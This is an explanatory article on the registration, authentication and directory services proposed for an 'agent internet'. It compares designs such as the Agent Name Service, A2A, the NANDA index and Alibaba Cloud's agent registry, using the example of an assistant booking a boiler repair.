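# Registration, authentication and scheduling services for AI agents: what an "agent internet" would require

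## What an agent internet is and why agents would need shared services

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions, such as calling other services or placing an order, with limited supervision. According to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), agents differ from chatbots, which deal only with their users, because they act on the outside world, and from traditional software because they can work without exact instructions. The person or organisation an agent works for is its principal, and the organisation that runs it is the agent operator. The two are often different parties.

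An agent internet, sometimes called an "internet of agents", is a set of shared services and protocols through which agents with different owners could find, verify and work with each other. The technical proposals mostly describe additions to the existing Internet. Park and Siddique (2026), in *Architectural Requirements for Supporting AI Agents on the Internet*, explicitly rule out a separate Internet and want new protocols only where existing ones demonstrably fail. Xu, Li and Zhu (2026), in *Architecture for Agentic Overlay Networks*, propose a layer of agent services on top of today's addressing and encryption, an idea that also appears in China's national standards. Both are drafts that individuals submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises the Internet's protocols. Neither is a standard, and the cited version of the draft by Xu and colleagues expired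 in November 2026.

Xu and colleagues concede that their design has little use where one party controls all the agents, tools and credentials. The case for an agent internet therefore depends on agents needing to deal with strangers. Suppose a resident's boiler fails, and the resident tells an assistant agent to get it repaired this week for less than a set sum. A small repair firm has an agent that takes bookings, but the resident has never heard of the firm, the two agents run on different companies' software, and neither side has an account with the other. The assistant has to find the firm's agent, check it and make a booking with it, and the resident will then let someone they don't know into their home to work on a gas appliance.

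### What the present Internet supplies

If the assistant knows the firm's web address, much of the infrastructure for reaching the firm already exists. The Domain Name System (DNS) is a directory, divided among many servers, that translates a name into the numerical address of a computer. A lookup starts at the root servers, which point to the servers for an ending such as .com, and those point to the servers responsible for the firm's own name.

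Connecting to a computer does not show whose it is, so the web uses pairs of keys to establish that. A key is a very long number. Software generates the two keys in a pair together. The owner keeps the private key secret and can give the public key to anyone. The keys are mathematically linked in a way that makes it infeasible to work out the private key from the public one.

The owner's software makes a digital signature by combining a message with the private key to produce another number. Anyone who has the message, the signature and the public key can check the signature. The check fails if even one character of the message has changed, or if the signature was made with a different private key. A valid signature therefore shows that the holder of a particular key signed exactly these words, but not who the holder is or whether the words are true.

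A certificate closes part of that gap. It is a statement, signed by an organisation called a certificate authority, that a certain public key belongs to a certain domain name. Before signing, the authority tests whether the applicant controls the name, for instance by asking them to put a particular file on the site. When a browser connects, the site sends its certificate and signs some fresh data to show that it holds the matching private key. The browser checks both signatures, confirms that the authority is on its list of trusted ones, and warns the user if any check fails. This exchange is part of TLS, the protocol that encrypts traffic to "https" sites. It proves only that the site controls its domain name, so a swindler who buys a plausible boiler-repair domain can get a valid certificate for it.

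Logins were designed for people. Chan and colleagues give the example of a Gmail account, which nobody can open without access to a phone number. Software usually works through a person's existing account, using an access token. If the assistant needs the resident's calendar, the resident logs in to the calendar service and approves the request, and the service issues the assistant a token, a string of characters to attach to each later request. The token gives the assistant access to the calendar, perhaps for reading only, until it expires or the resident cancels it. OAuth is the usual framework for issuing such tokens. This method depends on the resident already having an account with the service, so it doesn't work with the boiler firm, where the resident has none.

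Two newer standards are better suited to parties who share no account. A decentralized identifier is a name that its owner can create without a central issuer. Looking it up returns a short document that lists public keys, and the owner proves control by signing something with a matching private key. A verifiable credential is a statement about someone or something, written in a standard format and signed by an issuer. The subject keeps it and can show it to anyone it chooses. A licensing body could sign one stating that the firm may work on gas boilers. The firm's agent would present it, and the assistant would check the signature and whether the body had since cancelled the licence.

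Agents that use decentralized identifiers and credentials still have to trust somebody. One person can create thousands of these identifiers in an afternoon, enough for a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many. A credential is only as trustworthy as its issuer, so the assistant needs some way to know which licensing bodies are real.

### Where this falls short for strangers

With these pieces, the assistant can reach a known address, confirm that it belongs to the domain it names, and use accounts the resident already holds. Park and Siddique note that a server can still verify a certificate or accept a valid token without establishing which agent is acting, who delegated the job to it, whether it may pass the job on, or whether the purchase breaks a spending limit. Delegation here means passing limited authority from a principal to an agent, or from one agent to another.

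Agents also lack a good way to search for one another. DNS looks up names, but the assistant starts with a need, such as finding someone to repair a gas boiler in this part of town this week. A search engine would find repair firms, but it returns pages written for people, with no standard description of what a firm's agent can do or how to address it.

Access tokens work only within the service that issued them. Chan and colleagues note that a token cannot link one agent's activity across several counterparties or tie a sub-agent to the agent that created it. If the assistant starts one helper to compare prices and another to make the booking, the firm cannot tell that the two are related.

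Timing causes a more mundane problem. A model may work for minutes before it answers, and Park and Siddique point out that firewalls and other network equipment can drop an idle connection while the task continues at the other end. An assistant that simply repeats its request may book a second engineer, which could cost money.

For many purchases, it will be enough for the assistant to open the firm's website, fill in the form and pay by card, as a person does. This gets easier as agents improve. In 2025, Chan and colleagues wrote that agents struggled with interfaces made for people, but warned that this might soon change, so any effort to steer agents into channels of their own could be time-sensitive. Agents' difficulty with web forms is therefore a poor long-term argument for shared services.

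The better argument for shared services concerns what each side can know about the other's software and who authorized it. In an opinion piece, *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026) argue that checking a user or a device used to be enough, but now the other side also needs to know which agent is acting, for whom, with whose permission, for how long, and whether anyone can withdraw that permission. A web form that an agent has filled in provides almost none of this information.

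### What MCP and A2A do, and what they leave open

Two open protocols already give agents a common language, and the same body, the Agentic AI Foundation, hosts both. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an AI application to tools and data, such as a calendar or a company's booking system. Before it, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, every new data source needed a custom connection. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) count close to half a billion downloads a month across their main software kits. (Downloads are a loose measure of use, since automated systems fetch the same package again and again.)

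Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, connects one agent to another. Under the A2A specification, an agent's operator publishes an agent card, a file that lists the agent's identity, skills, address and authentication requirements. The boiler firm's card might list "gas boiler repair". The assistant would read the card and send a message. The firm's agent would then open a task with its own identifier. The task's status might change to "input required" while the agent asks for the boiler's model, and later to "completed". Neither agent sees the other's memory or tools.

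A2A is in use. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) lists more than 150 supporting organisations, as well as production systems in finance, supply chains and phones. One of these is Huawei's assistant Celia, which hands tasks to agents inside other companies' apps. In most of these settings, the parties already know each other through a platform or a contract. By contrast, Lumar's *A2A agent card*, vendor documentation from July 2026, records no public agent card on the open web with a verifiably identified publisher, although server logs show agents requesting the file. On that evidence, a specification exists for the boiler scenario, but hardly anyone uses it that way.

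Wider use would not settle whom to trust either. A shared message format lets agents read each other's messages, much as a standard invoice lets companies read each other's bills, but a fraudster can use either one. Version 1.0 of A2A, from March 2026, added signed agent cards. A signature shows that the card comes from the holder of a certain key and that nobody has altered it since, but it doesn't show whether a claim on the card, such as "gas boiler repair", is true.

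A2A treats a remote agent as an ordinary business web application and reuses the security that companies already have. As a result, the calling agent must get its credentials outside the protocol, as Red Hat (2025) described before version 1.0. Business partners can arrange this routinely, but the resident's assistant has no such way to get credentials for a firm it discovered ten seconds ago.

AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) makes a similar complaint about version 1.0.1 of the specification, which leaves open by design what a permission covers, how long it lasts and how to revoke it. AGNTCY promotes its own identity service, so it has an interest in pointing out this gap, but readers can confirm the gap in the specification.

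Sources disagree about how much of this requires anything new. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, argues that very little does. A typical MCP deployment involves a user, an application, several servers and the login systems behind them. Tabata considers questions such as which login system governs which resource to be old ones, which OAuth and its companion standard OpenID Connect have handled for years. The latest MCP revision mainly spells out how to apply those answers. That seems right for a company that already runs such systems and can decide which others to accept. It helps much less with the boiler firm, where the two sides have no login system they both recognise. Park and Siddique would also build on OAuth, but they say it does not yet settle, among other things, how to delegate authority through a chain of agents or how to cancel that authority along the chain.

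### Infrastructure outside the agent

Chan and colleagues make the most general argument for building such services, which they call "agent infrastructure". They define this as technical systems and shared protocols that are outside agents and shape how agents interact with the world. They distinguish it from work on the agent itself, such as training it to follow instructions or resist manipulation. In their analogy, road safety benefits both from training, which improves the driver, and from traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras, which improve what happens when drivers meet.

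The argument for shared infrastructure is that training changes only one developer's agent, while the agents that meet online come from many developers, and nobody on the receiving end can inspect how a stranger's agent was made. Agents are also hard to make resistant to manipulation, so a cautious firm will want outside assurance before letting one handle anything valuable. Infrastructure can provide that assurance. It can also limit the damage an unsafe agent does, however its developer trained it, if other parties refuse to deal with agents that lack certain safeguards, much as browsers flag sites without HTTPS.

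The paper sorts the infrastructure by three functions:

- **Attribution** ties actions and properties to a particular agent, its user or another responsible party. For the boiler firm this could mean a link from the agent to a registered company, plus a certificate about how the agent handles customers' data.
- **Interaction** covers the means by which agents deal with others: communication protocols, separate channels for agent traffic, points at which a human can step in, and devices that make promises binding. An escrow service that holds the resident's payment until the boiler works would be one.
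- **Response** means detecting harm and repairing it, through incident reports and ways to undo an agent's actions, with identifiers to help trace the source.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that only some of these tools help whoever adopts them first. A company that adds human review of its own agents benefits immediately, but identifiers and communication protocols, which are the core of an agent internet, are of little use until others recognise them. A dominant company may also prefer that they stay incompatible. The paper compares this to restaurants being unable to transfer their Yelp profiles to Google.

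A bad design can be hard to remove once everyone depends on it. The Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between the Internet's networks, lets any network claim a route without proof. In 2008 a Pakistani provider trying to block YouTube at home accidentally took it down worldwide, but networks have since been slow to adopt a version that lets them verify such claims.

Certifiers can also fail. TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites, often without checking them, and the paper cites a 2009 study by Benjamin Edelman that found sites with the seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. A registry that gave badges to boiler firms with as little checking would leave the resident worse off.

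The paper lists research directions but reports no trials of them, so its case rests largely on analogy, mainly to https and the online commerce it made possible. The analogy makes the proposal look slightly stronger than it is. Https succeeded by proving one narrow fact, control of a domain name, which a machine can test in seconds. But Chan and colleagues say it may not yet be possible to meaningfully certify several of the facts people want to establish about agents, such as how reliably one behaves.

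### Six questions about one boiler

The repair can be divided into five steps, each of which requires a different service, and a sixth question applies to all of them.

1. **Is the firm's agent registered?** A registry is a service that admits agents, gives each an identifier and keeps its record up to date. The assistant would want to know that such a record exists and which person or company answers for it.
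2. **How does the assistant find it?** A directory answers searches by name or by ability. Park and Siddique and Xu and colleagues both insist that turning up in the results proves nothing about whether an agent is safe or suitable.
3. **Is this really the firm's agent?** Authentication is the check, at the moment of contact, that the agent is the one it claims to be. An impostor can copy a genuine firm's card word for word.
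4. **What may each agent do?** Authorization settles this, and it cuts both ways. The firm needs to know that the assistant can commit the resident's money, and the resident needs to know that a price quoted by the firm's agent binds the firm.
5. **Who does the work, and when?** Scheduling has to match an engineer, a spare part and an hour when the resident is at home. The part may come through a supplier whose own agent neither side has dealt with before.
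6. **Who answers if it goes wrong?** The engineer may never arrive, or the boiler may leak a week later. Chan and colleagues say plainly that tying an agent to a legal identity does not decide how to divide liability for what it did. Komaitis and Chowdhury fear that, in a long enough chain of agents and platforms, "attribution may survive technically while accountability disappears in practice". The resident could then hold a complete, signed record of every step and still have nobody who is obliged to fix the boiler.

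## Registering an agent: from application to cancellation

Before an assistant can check the boiler firm's booking agent against a registry, someone has to register that agent. The most detailed public design for this is the Agent Name Service (ANS). It began as a 2025 paper, *Agent Name Service (ANS)*, by Vineeth Sai Narajala and three colleagues. Huang, Narajala and colleagues took the idea to the IETF in May 2025, in a document of the same title.

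In the first version of the Agent Name Service, the registry answered searches and gave each agent one certificate and a six-part name that included its provider and ability. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) replaced most of this. An agent's name now combines a version number and a domain name, the registry records every registration in a public log, and independent directories handle searches.

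That draft, from April 2026, expired in October. In November the Linux Foundation launched ANS as one of its projects, with 11 supporting organisations and a specification in seven documents. The documents are still drafts, according to the project's home page, Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*. One registry is already running. GoDaddy's *ANS Developer Documentation* gives a production address where the company, a large seller of domain names, accepts registrations.

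### What the firm submits and what the registry checks

Suppose the firm's agent runs at bookings.example.com. The host, either the firm or a software company, sends the registry the domain name, a version number such as 1.0.0, a display name and at least one address where the agent answers. The host also generates a public and a private key. It sends the registry a certificate request that contains the public key and is signed with the private key, which the host never shares.

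The registry then checks that the applicant controls the domain. Like a web certificate authority, it requires the applicant to publish a random value in the domain's DNS records or in a file on the site. An applicant who fails this check cannot register.

If the firm listed description files, such as an A2A agent card, the registry downloads them and checks that they match what the firm submitted. It also checks for DNSSEC, which adds signatures to DNS answers, but only notes if it is missing.

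None of these checks establishes who the registrant is. The firm can add a certificate for which an authority has checked that the company legally exists, or give its Legal Entity Identifier, an international code for organisations. Both are optional, so the swindler who could get a web certificate can register an agent too.

GoDaddy's design document, *Agent Name Service*, partly answers this by pointing out that an impostor on a new domain starts with no track record. That protects a company paying a supplier it has used for years, but it does much less for the resident, who has no history with the honest firm either.

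The link is weaker still if a software company hosts the boiler firm's agent under its own domain, because the test then proves only that the software company controls that domain. The boiler firm can fix this by signing a credential that authorises the host to register on its behalf, but again the design doesn't require it.

### The identifier and its two certificates

If the checks succeed, the agent gets the name `ans://v1.0.0.bookings.example.com` and two certificates. One is an ordinary web certificate for the domain. The other is an identity certificate that contains the full name, including the version number.

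The split exists because the rules for public certificate authorities forbid putting this kind of name in a web server's certificate. A private authority run by the registry or a partner has to issue the identity certificate instead. Browsers and other standard software don't trust private authorities, so anyone who wants to check an identity certificate must first install that authority's key. In effect, ANS needs its own list of trusted authorities alongside the web's.

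The registry then writes the registration into the log. Nobody can edit it after that, so any change requires a new version and a new entry. The firm also publishes several DNS records that point to the agent's description and its log entry. The April draft places the publication of these records both before and after the log entry. GoDaddy's documentation places it before, which seems safer because an agent with faulty records could otherwise get a permanent entry. Courtney and colleagues set a target of under two minutes for a typical activation.

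### How the log proves an entry is there

A transparency log is a public record that its operator can add to but not alter. The log might hold a million entries, and an assistant needs to confirm that the firm's entry is among them without downloading them all.

The log relies on a hash function, which turns data of any length into a fixed-length number called a hash. ANS uses SHA-256, whose hashes are 32 bytes long. Changing one character of the data produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same hash.

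The operator hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats the pairing and hashing until a single hash, called the root, remains. The operator then signs the root together with the number of entries. Changing any old entry would change the root, because every entry feeds into it.

Take a log with four entries, of which the firm's is the third:

1. The assistant hashes the firm's entry.
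2. The log supplies the hash of the fourth entry, and the assistant hashes the two together.
3. The log supplies the joint hash of the first and second entries, and the assistant hashes that with its previous result.
4. If the outcome equals the signed root, the firm's entry is in the log.

The proof took two hashes for four entries, and each further hash doubles the number of entries it can cover. For *n* entries, the proof needs log₂ *n* hashes, rounded up. A million entries need 20 hashes, since 2²⁰ is just over a million, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. Sending the hashes of all the entries would take 32 megabytes. A billion entries would need only 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

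The receipt that an assistant downloads also contains the entry and a signature. In the demonstration that comes with GoDaddy's *ans* (2026), an open-source version of the registry and log, the receipt was 1,602 bytes.

A second kind of proof compares two signed roots from different dates and shows that the later log contains the earlier one unchanged. An auditor who keeps old roots can catch an operator that deletes or rewrites entries. The design also requires the operator to publish each root on a shared ledger that somebody else runs, to stop it from backdating entries.

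Courtney and colleagues concede that the guarantees weaken if the registry and the log operator collude, and that one company may run both. The outside ledger then becomes the main safeguard. It can reveal that someone rewrote the log's history, but not that an entry was false when the registry made it, such as one listing a swindler as a gas engineer.

A receipt can also go out of date, because it proves that the registry entered the agent, but the registry may have cancelled the entry since. An assistant that relied on last month's receipt alone could book an engineer through a cancelled agent. GoDaddy's code therefore issues separate status tokens that last one hour.

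### Renewal, suspension and revocation

Registrations expire, and the one in the April draft's worked example lasts seven months. To renew a registration, the host sends a new certificate request, the registry repeats the domain test, and a new entry is added to the log. The registry can't renew on the firm's behalf because it doesn't hold the keys.

A domain can change hands between renewals. To detect this, the registry repeats the domain test, monitors public ownership records and watches for a different account trying to register the same domain. If control has changed, it must revoke the old registration. Until it notices the change, the buyer of the boiler firm's domain benefits from the firm's reputation, which gives a fraudster a reason to buy the domain of a firm that is closing down.

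ANS has no way to suspend a credential temporarily. In the April draft, independent monitors compare an agent's live DNS records and description with the log. If more than one reports a mismatch and the registry confirms it, the registry publishes a reversible notice, and directories drop the agent from their results. In GoDaddy's design document, the registry only logs a warning, and the agent stays active with working certificates. Requiring reports from more than one monitor stops a rival from disabling the firm's agent with a single false report. But an assistant that already has the agent's address may never learn of the warning.

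The trigger in both cases is a mismatch in the records. The registry doesn't judge conduct, so even if twenty residents complained that the firm took their deposits and vanished, their complaints would not trigger any action under this procedure.

Either the host or the registry can start revoking a version of an agent, and the revocation is permanent. The private authority cancels the identity certificate, and under the draft's targets others should be able to see the cancellation within five minutes. The registry logs the cancellation and the host removes the DNS records. The agent keeps running, and its web certificate can remain valid because a different authority issued it. An assistant that checks only the web certificate, as browsers do, would not detect the revocation.

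### Alibaba's service, which starts with the registrant

Alibaba Cloud's Agent Trust Service uses many of the same mechanisms but first verifies the person or company registering the agent. According to *Register your first agent*, a registrant must submit a name, the type and number of an identity document and an image of it, then pass a manual review before registering an agent.

Alibaba Cloud's *My agents* describes the remaining steps. The applicant fills in a form with the domain, version and addresses, then adds a DNS record to prove control of the domain. Alibaba Cloud checks the record and passes the application to CNNIC, the body that runs China's .cn domain. CNNIC repeats the domain check, reviews the registrant's information, issues the identity certificate and writes the log entry. The certificate request includes the registrant's name, so anyone who later checks the certificate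 can see the name as well as the domain. This process is separate from China's planned national identity codes for agents.

| Does the registry verify... | ANS, April 2026 draft | Alibaba Cloud's service |
|---|---|---|
| who the registrant is? | Only if the registrant opts in | Yes, by manual review of a document |
| control of the domain? | Yes | Yes, twice |
| possession of the private key? | Yes | Yes |
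| that the version number matches the running software? | No, the host declares it | No, the applicant types it in |
| that the agent is competent or honest? | No | No |

Alibaba Cloud also labels agents "basic", "enhanced" or "advanced" according to which DNS records the owner has published. The labels don't measure quality, and an owner can move up a level by adding records, without a new review of the agent or the company.

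As in ANS, revocation is irreversible, and none of the service's listed statuses amounts to a temporary suspension. Manual review makes the service slower than ANS, but it means that somebody has checked the name behind the agent, which is what the resident most needs from a registry. A forged or borrowed document could still pass the review, and the checked name belongs to whoever registers the agent, which may be a software company acting for the boiler firm.

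Checking the registrant doesn't require a central registry. Domain Brief's *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben*, a German newsletter article, describes a proposal, Groundmark, that works without one. The owner publishes the agent's public key in DNS, the agent signs its requests, and an identity service confirms who the operator is and must disclose how it checked. Requiring this disclosure would improve the other designs too, since "verified" can mean anything from an automated email to a visit in person.

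### What counts as one agent

"The agent" could mean at least four things. The *model* is the trained network, which an AI company may supply to thousands of customers. A *version* is a particular combination of model, instructions, tools and code. A *deployment* is a version that an operator has set up at a specific address. A *running copy* is one process handling one job, such as a single resident's booking, and may last only seconds.

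ANS registers a declared version at a domain, which comes closest to a deployment. It doesn't require the registrant to name the model. The software also doesn't have to be an AI agent, since GoDaddy's design document explicitly allows web crawlers and ordinary company services to register.

The version number is the weakest part of the record. The host chooses it, and nothing in the certificate request measures the software, so the firm can replace everything behind its address and keep calling it 1.0.0. GoDaddy's *Agent Name Service* states: "No mechanism binds the label to the running code." Courtney and colleagues write, incorrectly, that the identity certificate ties a specific code version to a domain.

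The same document states that an agent should be registered again after a change to its code, model weights, prompt templates, safety settings or message format, to the tools it may use, or to the collection of documents it consults. It also states that the protocol can't enforce this.

Applying the list literally would overwhelm the system. The boiler firm may update its price list every week, and the AI company that supplies its model may change the model without the firm doing anything. If a million agents each changed one listed item a day, registries would have to process about 42,000 registrations an hour. The April draft's target for a registry is 1,000 an hour. The domain tests and certificates would be the bottleneck. The log could handle the load, since a year of such entries would lengthen each proof to only 29 hashes.

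A narrower rule might require a new registration only when a change would alter another party's decision to deal with the agent. A different model, a new power to take payments or looser safety settings would then require one, but a new price list would not. The rule is hard to apply to prompts, because one added sentence could make a helpful booking agent tell every caller to replace the boiler, and outsiders can't judge a prompt they can't see.

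The firm could at least log a hash of its prompt and settings at each change, without revealing their content. In a dispute, it would have to produce a text that matches the hash, though this wouldn't prove that the agent was running on that text. Proving that would require something like a protected processor that measures the software it loads and signs the result, which Courtney and colleagues leave to future work.

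Scoring could make matters worse. In its document, GoDaddy expects separate rating services to treat agents that re-register often, with small changes, as well maintained. A firm could then improve its score by regularly raising an agent's version number and changing nothing else.

Registries can't sensibly list each running copy of an agent when a copy may last only ten seconds. Alibaba Cloud accepts registrations only through its web console, and ANS has a target registration time of two minutes. The simplest arrangement is for every copy at an address to share one registration and one private key. Outsiders then can't tell which copy quoted a price, and a thief who takes the key from one copy can pose as all of them.

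It would be better to register only the long-lived deployment and let it sign a credential for each copy. Each credential would cover one job and expire after a few minutes, so nobody would need to revoke it. The copy would present it together with the firm's certificate. But only the firm would have records of what each copy did, and it might have a reason to destroy them.

### What a false identity costs

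One domain can have any number of subdomains, and each can carry an agent. Under ANS, a swindler who has paid for one domain could therefore use a short script to register a thousand fake repair firms, unless the registry charged for each one or limited the number. Courtney and colleagues leave fees to a later paper. CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* raises the domain industry's commercial interests, and a company that sells names has little reason to limit how many one customer takes.

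As of June 2026, GoDaddy's open-source code still listed the real domain-control test as work to be done, and its quick-start settings accepted any DNS records. Anyone who put the code online unchanged would be running a registry that checked almost nothing. Those settings are meant for local trials, and GoDaddy's production registry does require domain validation.

Moltbook, a social site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, shows what happens when registering an agent takes almost no effort. The site soon advertised about 1.5 million registered agents. In February, Gal Nagli of the security company Wiz reported that its exposed database listed only about 17,000 human owners, or roughly 88 agents for each. Anyone could run a loop to register unlimited agents, and the site had no way to tell whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script. The database also exposed the agents'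 access keys, so an intruder could have posted as any of them.

The average of 88 doesn't show how the agents were spread among owners, and many owners may have been experimenting rather than cheating. But the headline figure was useless for measuring how many independent parties were present. If a directory had ranked boiler firms by recommendations from such agents, one owner could have outvoted many others.

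Relying parties can respond by counting registrants instead of agents. Under ANS, they could treat everything under one domain as a single party, so a swindler would have to buy many domains, at a few dollars each, to pose as many parties. Alibaba Cloud's review makes this harder still, because each additional registrant needs another approved document.

Drake (2026), in *Agent Identity Registry System*, proposes using hardware to limit the number of identities. Many computers and security keys contain a chip with a manufacturer's certificate and a private key that nobody can copy out. To enrol, an agent proves that it can use such a chip. The registry stores a hash of the chip's public key and rejects any second identity that uses the same chip, so creating a thousand identities takes a thousand devices. If a security key costs $30, enrolling a population the size of Moltbook's would have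 cost $45 million.

That figure overstates the protection, because criminals who control networks of hijacked computers already have thousands of suitable chips without buying them. Drake acknowledges that a company running virtual machines can create virtual chips at will, and rates these lower. The rule of one identity per chip also applies only within one registry's namespace unless registries share their records. Drake's planned global namespace doesn't exist yet, so for now the same security key could enrol with several separate issuers.

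Drake's draft (the cited version expired in November 2026) lets agents that lack hardware enrol in the lowest of five tiers and build a reputation over time. But Drake encourages services to set different rules for each tier, and gives the example of a financial service that accepts only the top two. Agents that run as short-lived cloud functions or in containers, which are isolated software packages on shared machines, often wouldn't qualify for those two tiers. The boiler firm probably rents its booking agent from a cloud company and owns no server, so it would rank below a swindler who owns many security keys.

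Tying an identity to hardware also doesn't establish who is responsible for the agent. Drake designed the system for agents that may have no human operator, and a contact address for one is optional. A registrar can disable a lost device or withdraw a nickname, but nobody can revoke an identity once it is created, because Drake thinks a bad reputation should follow an agent forever. However, the reputation is attached to the chip, so an owner could escape it by buying a new chip.

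## Finding an agent: directories and searches by ability

Registration gives the boiler firm's agent a name, but the resident's assistant doesn't have that name, so it must search by the job it needs done. A lookup by name has one right answer, while a search may find four hundred agents whose descriptions mention gas boilers. The search therefore needs a way to rank them, even though the best agent may have the worst description.

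Under A2A, an operator puts the agent card at a fixed path on its domain. An assistant that knows the domain can fetch the card, but the protocol doesn't specify how the assistant learns of the domain. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, looked for cards on 36.1 million domains and found 310, about one for every 116,000. Even if every boiler firm had a card, somebody would still have to collect the cards and make them searchable.

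### Looking up a name in two steps

*Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to look up agents that often change or move between servers. Its NANDA index would hold a short record for each agent, containing an identifier, an expiry time and the web address of a longer document called AgentFacts. An assistant would send the index an agent's name and get back this record. AgentFacts lists the agent's skills, its current network addresses and any certificates or audit results. The index signs the short record, and credential issuers sign AgentFacts. Because the network addresses are in AgentFacts, a firm could move its agent to a new server every few minutes without changing the index.

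A third party can also host a copy of AgentFacts, so the assistant can read it without the firm learning who asked. A firm that could count the households looking for boiler repairs during a cold week might raise its prices.

The design limits each index record to 120 bytes, but the identifier, name and first web address in the paper's own example already total 130 characters. Raskar and colleagues concede that such small records limit searching, and they leave open whether outsiders may copy the index to build directories from it. The assistant would therefore need a separate search service to find an unfamiliar boiler firm. *Using the NANDA Index Architecture in Practice* (2025) describes working index software, with a web page for browsing agents and an interface for programs. Raskar and colleagues report no measurements of speed or scale.

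### A search, step by step

Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI) is a prototype from CNNIC and Alibaba Cloud, which already work together on Alibaba Cloud's agent registrations. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents*, divide the work among a root service, which keeps a list of approved registries, the registries themselves, and directories that copy the registries' records. A search for a boiler engineer would run like this:

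1. The registry publishes a description of the firm's agent, with its address, certificates, expiry date, status and abilities.
2. A directory gets the list of approved registries from the root, copies their descriptions and builds an index from them.
3. The assistant asks for gas boiler repair in this part of town, and the directory picks out the agents whose descriptions fit.
4. The directory drops agents with expired or revoked registrations, agents from registries that the root no longer trusts, and agents that fall short of the level of authentication the assistant requires.
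5. The assistant checks the remaining candidates' certificates and log entries for itself, and rejects any that fail before it opens a connection.

The last step protects the assistant from a directory that is out of date or dishonest. The paper gives no rule for ranking the candidates, so the assistant may still have to choose among dozens of them.

With each component on its own server, the prototype completed searches in 25 milliseconds on average and 99% of them within 165 milliseconds. It handled more than 29,000 searches a second, as well as 19,000 registrations. But Zhang and colleagues don't state how many agents the index held, which matters because a small index is quick to search. They also report lookups by name and searches by ability together. They didn't test whether the results suited the query, and they acknowledge that a valid identity doesn't guarantee good service.

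Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD) works more like a web search engine. *ARD Specification* (Bu, Guha and Smith, 2026) points out that most models currently choose tools by reading every available description at once, which becomes impractical with thousands of agents. Under ARD, which is still a proposal, the boiler firm would put a catalogue file on its own domain. Directories, called registries in ARD, would crawl the web for such files and index them. An entry can include sample questions, such as "Who can repair a gas boiler this week?", to help a directory match it to people's requests.

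According to API Evangelist's *ARD Registry API*, the only type of request a directory has to support is a plain-language search, which returns entries with a relevance score from 0 to 100. The score measures how well an entry fits the query, so a firm that scores 98 isn't necessarily better at repairing boilers than one that scores 60.

Publishing an entry was easier than getting it found. In *Helping agents discover my site search with Agentic Resource Discovery*, Buytaert describes adding one to a personal website in less than an hour. About a month after ARD's announcement, Buytaert checked the main domains of the eleven companies listed as contributors and could find a catalogue only at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face also ran an early directory, but Buytaert's queries returned only skills that Hugging Face itself hosted. OpenAI and Anthropic were not in the working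 group. A boiler firm that published an entry then would probably have waited a long time for it to bring in a customer. Google's *Announcing the Agentic Resource Discovery specification* offers businesses a hosted directory, which may help inside companies.

### Where the descriptions sit and who vouches for them

*The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service* (Muscariello, Pandey and Polic, 2025) describes a directory that uses fixed categories instead of free-text search. A publisher files each agent's record under one or more skills from a shared tree and can add domains, such as healthcare, and features, such as a fast response. One table maps each category to its records, and another maps each record to the servers that hold a copy. Many computers hold parts of these tables, so no single company has to run the directory. Each record's identifier is a hash of its contents, which lets an assistant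 that retrieves the record detect any change a server has made.

Every query must name a skill, and the result is the overlap of the lists. Suppose the directory holds these three:

- the skill "boiler repair" lists agents A, B, C and D
- the domain "licensed gas work" lists C, D and G
- the feature "home visits" lists B, C, D and F

Only C and D are on all three lists, so the assistant gets those two. If the list for a domain is missing, the design ignores that condition, which is a poor default when the condition concerns safety. Without the "licensed gas work" list, for example, the assistant would also get B, a firm that never claimed to have a gas licence, and might not learn that the directory had skipped the condition.

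The design returns search results in no specified order and leaves ranking to future work. Publishers can choose whether to sign their records, so each relying party must decide whether to accept unsigned ones. The paper describes several ways to speed up searches but reports no measurements of them.

In OpenAgenet (OAN), the design described in Jinliang Xu's *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper* (2026), a committee decides who may run a directory and which subject areas it may cover, and records its decisions on a blockchain. A root service turns these decisions into credentials for the directories. The root service also checks each agent's registration and signs the resulting record. A directory authorized to cover household repairs must not list medical agents, even if it obtains their records. Directories sign their answers so that they can't later deny them.

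This gives the resident some reason to trust a household-repairs directory, provided the committee chose its operator well, but much less reason to trust the firms listed in it. Xu includes false descriptions of ability among the threats that OAN doesn't fully address, and acknowledges that a captured committee or a compromised root could produce evidence that looks valid.

Xu tested how quickly new entries reach the directories. On a single Windows computer, about 5,000 entries took 21 to 24 seconds, depending on the mix of entries and the number of directories. In an earlier test on three computers, 2,000 entries took a median of 488 seconds, or about four entries a second, compared with more than 200 a second on the single computer. The network may explain some of the gap, but the earlier test also used a different version of the software and submitted fewer entries at once, so the results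 don't show how much. Every entry arrived in every run. Neither test measured whether a search found the right agent. Xu's November 2026 technical monograph, *OpenAgenet*, lists gathering complete evidence from a live network as future work.

AgentDNS, a 2025 proposal described by Zhang and colleagues, would combine naming, search and billing for agents from different vendors. The table compares it with the other proposals.

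| Design | Where the description sits | Who vouches for it | State and tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A card alone | On the operator's domain | The operator, if it signs the card | In use, but rare on public domains |
| NANDA index | In AgentFacts, on the operator's site or a third party's | Credential issuers | Software exists; no measurements |
| AGNTCY directory | On many servers, under fixed categories | The publisher, if it signs the record | Software exists; no measurements |
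| AgentDNS | In a shared root system | The root system's operator | Proposal |
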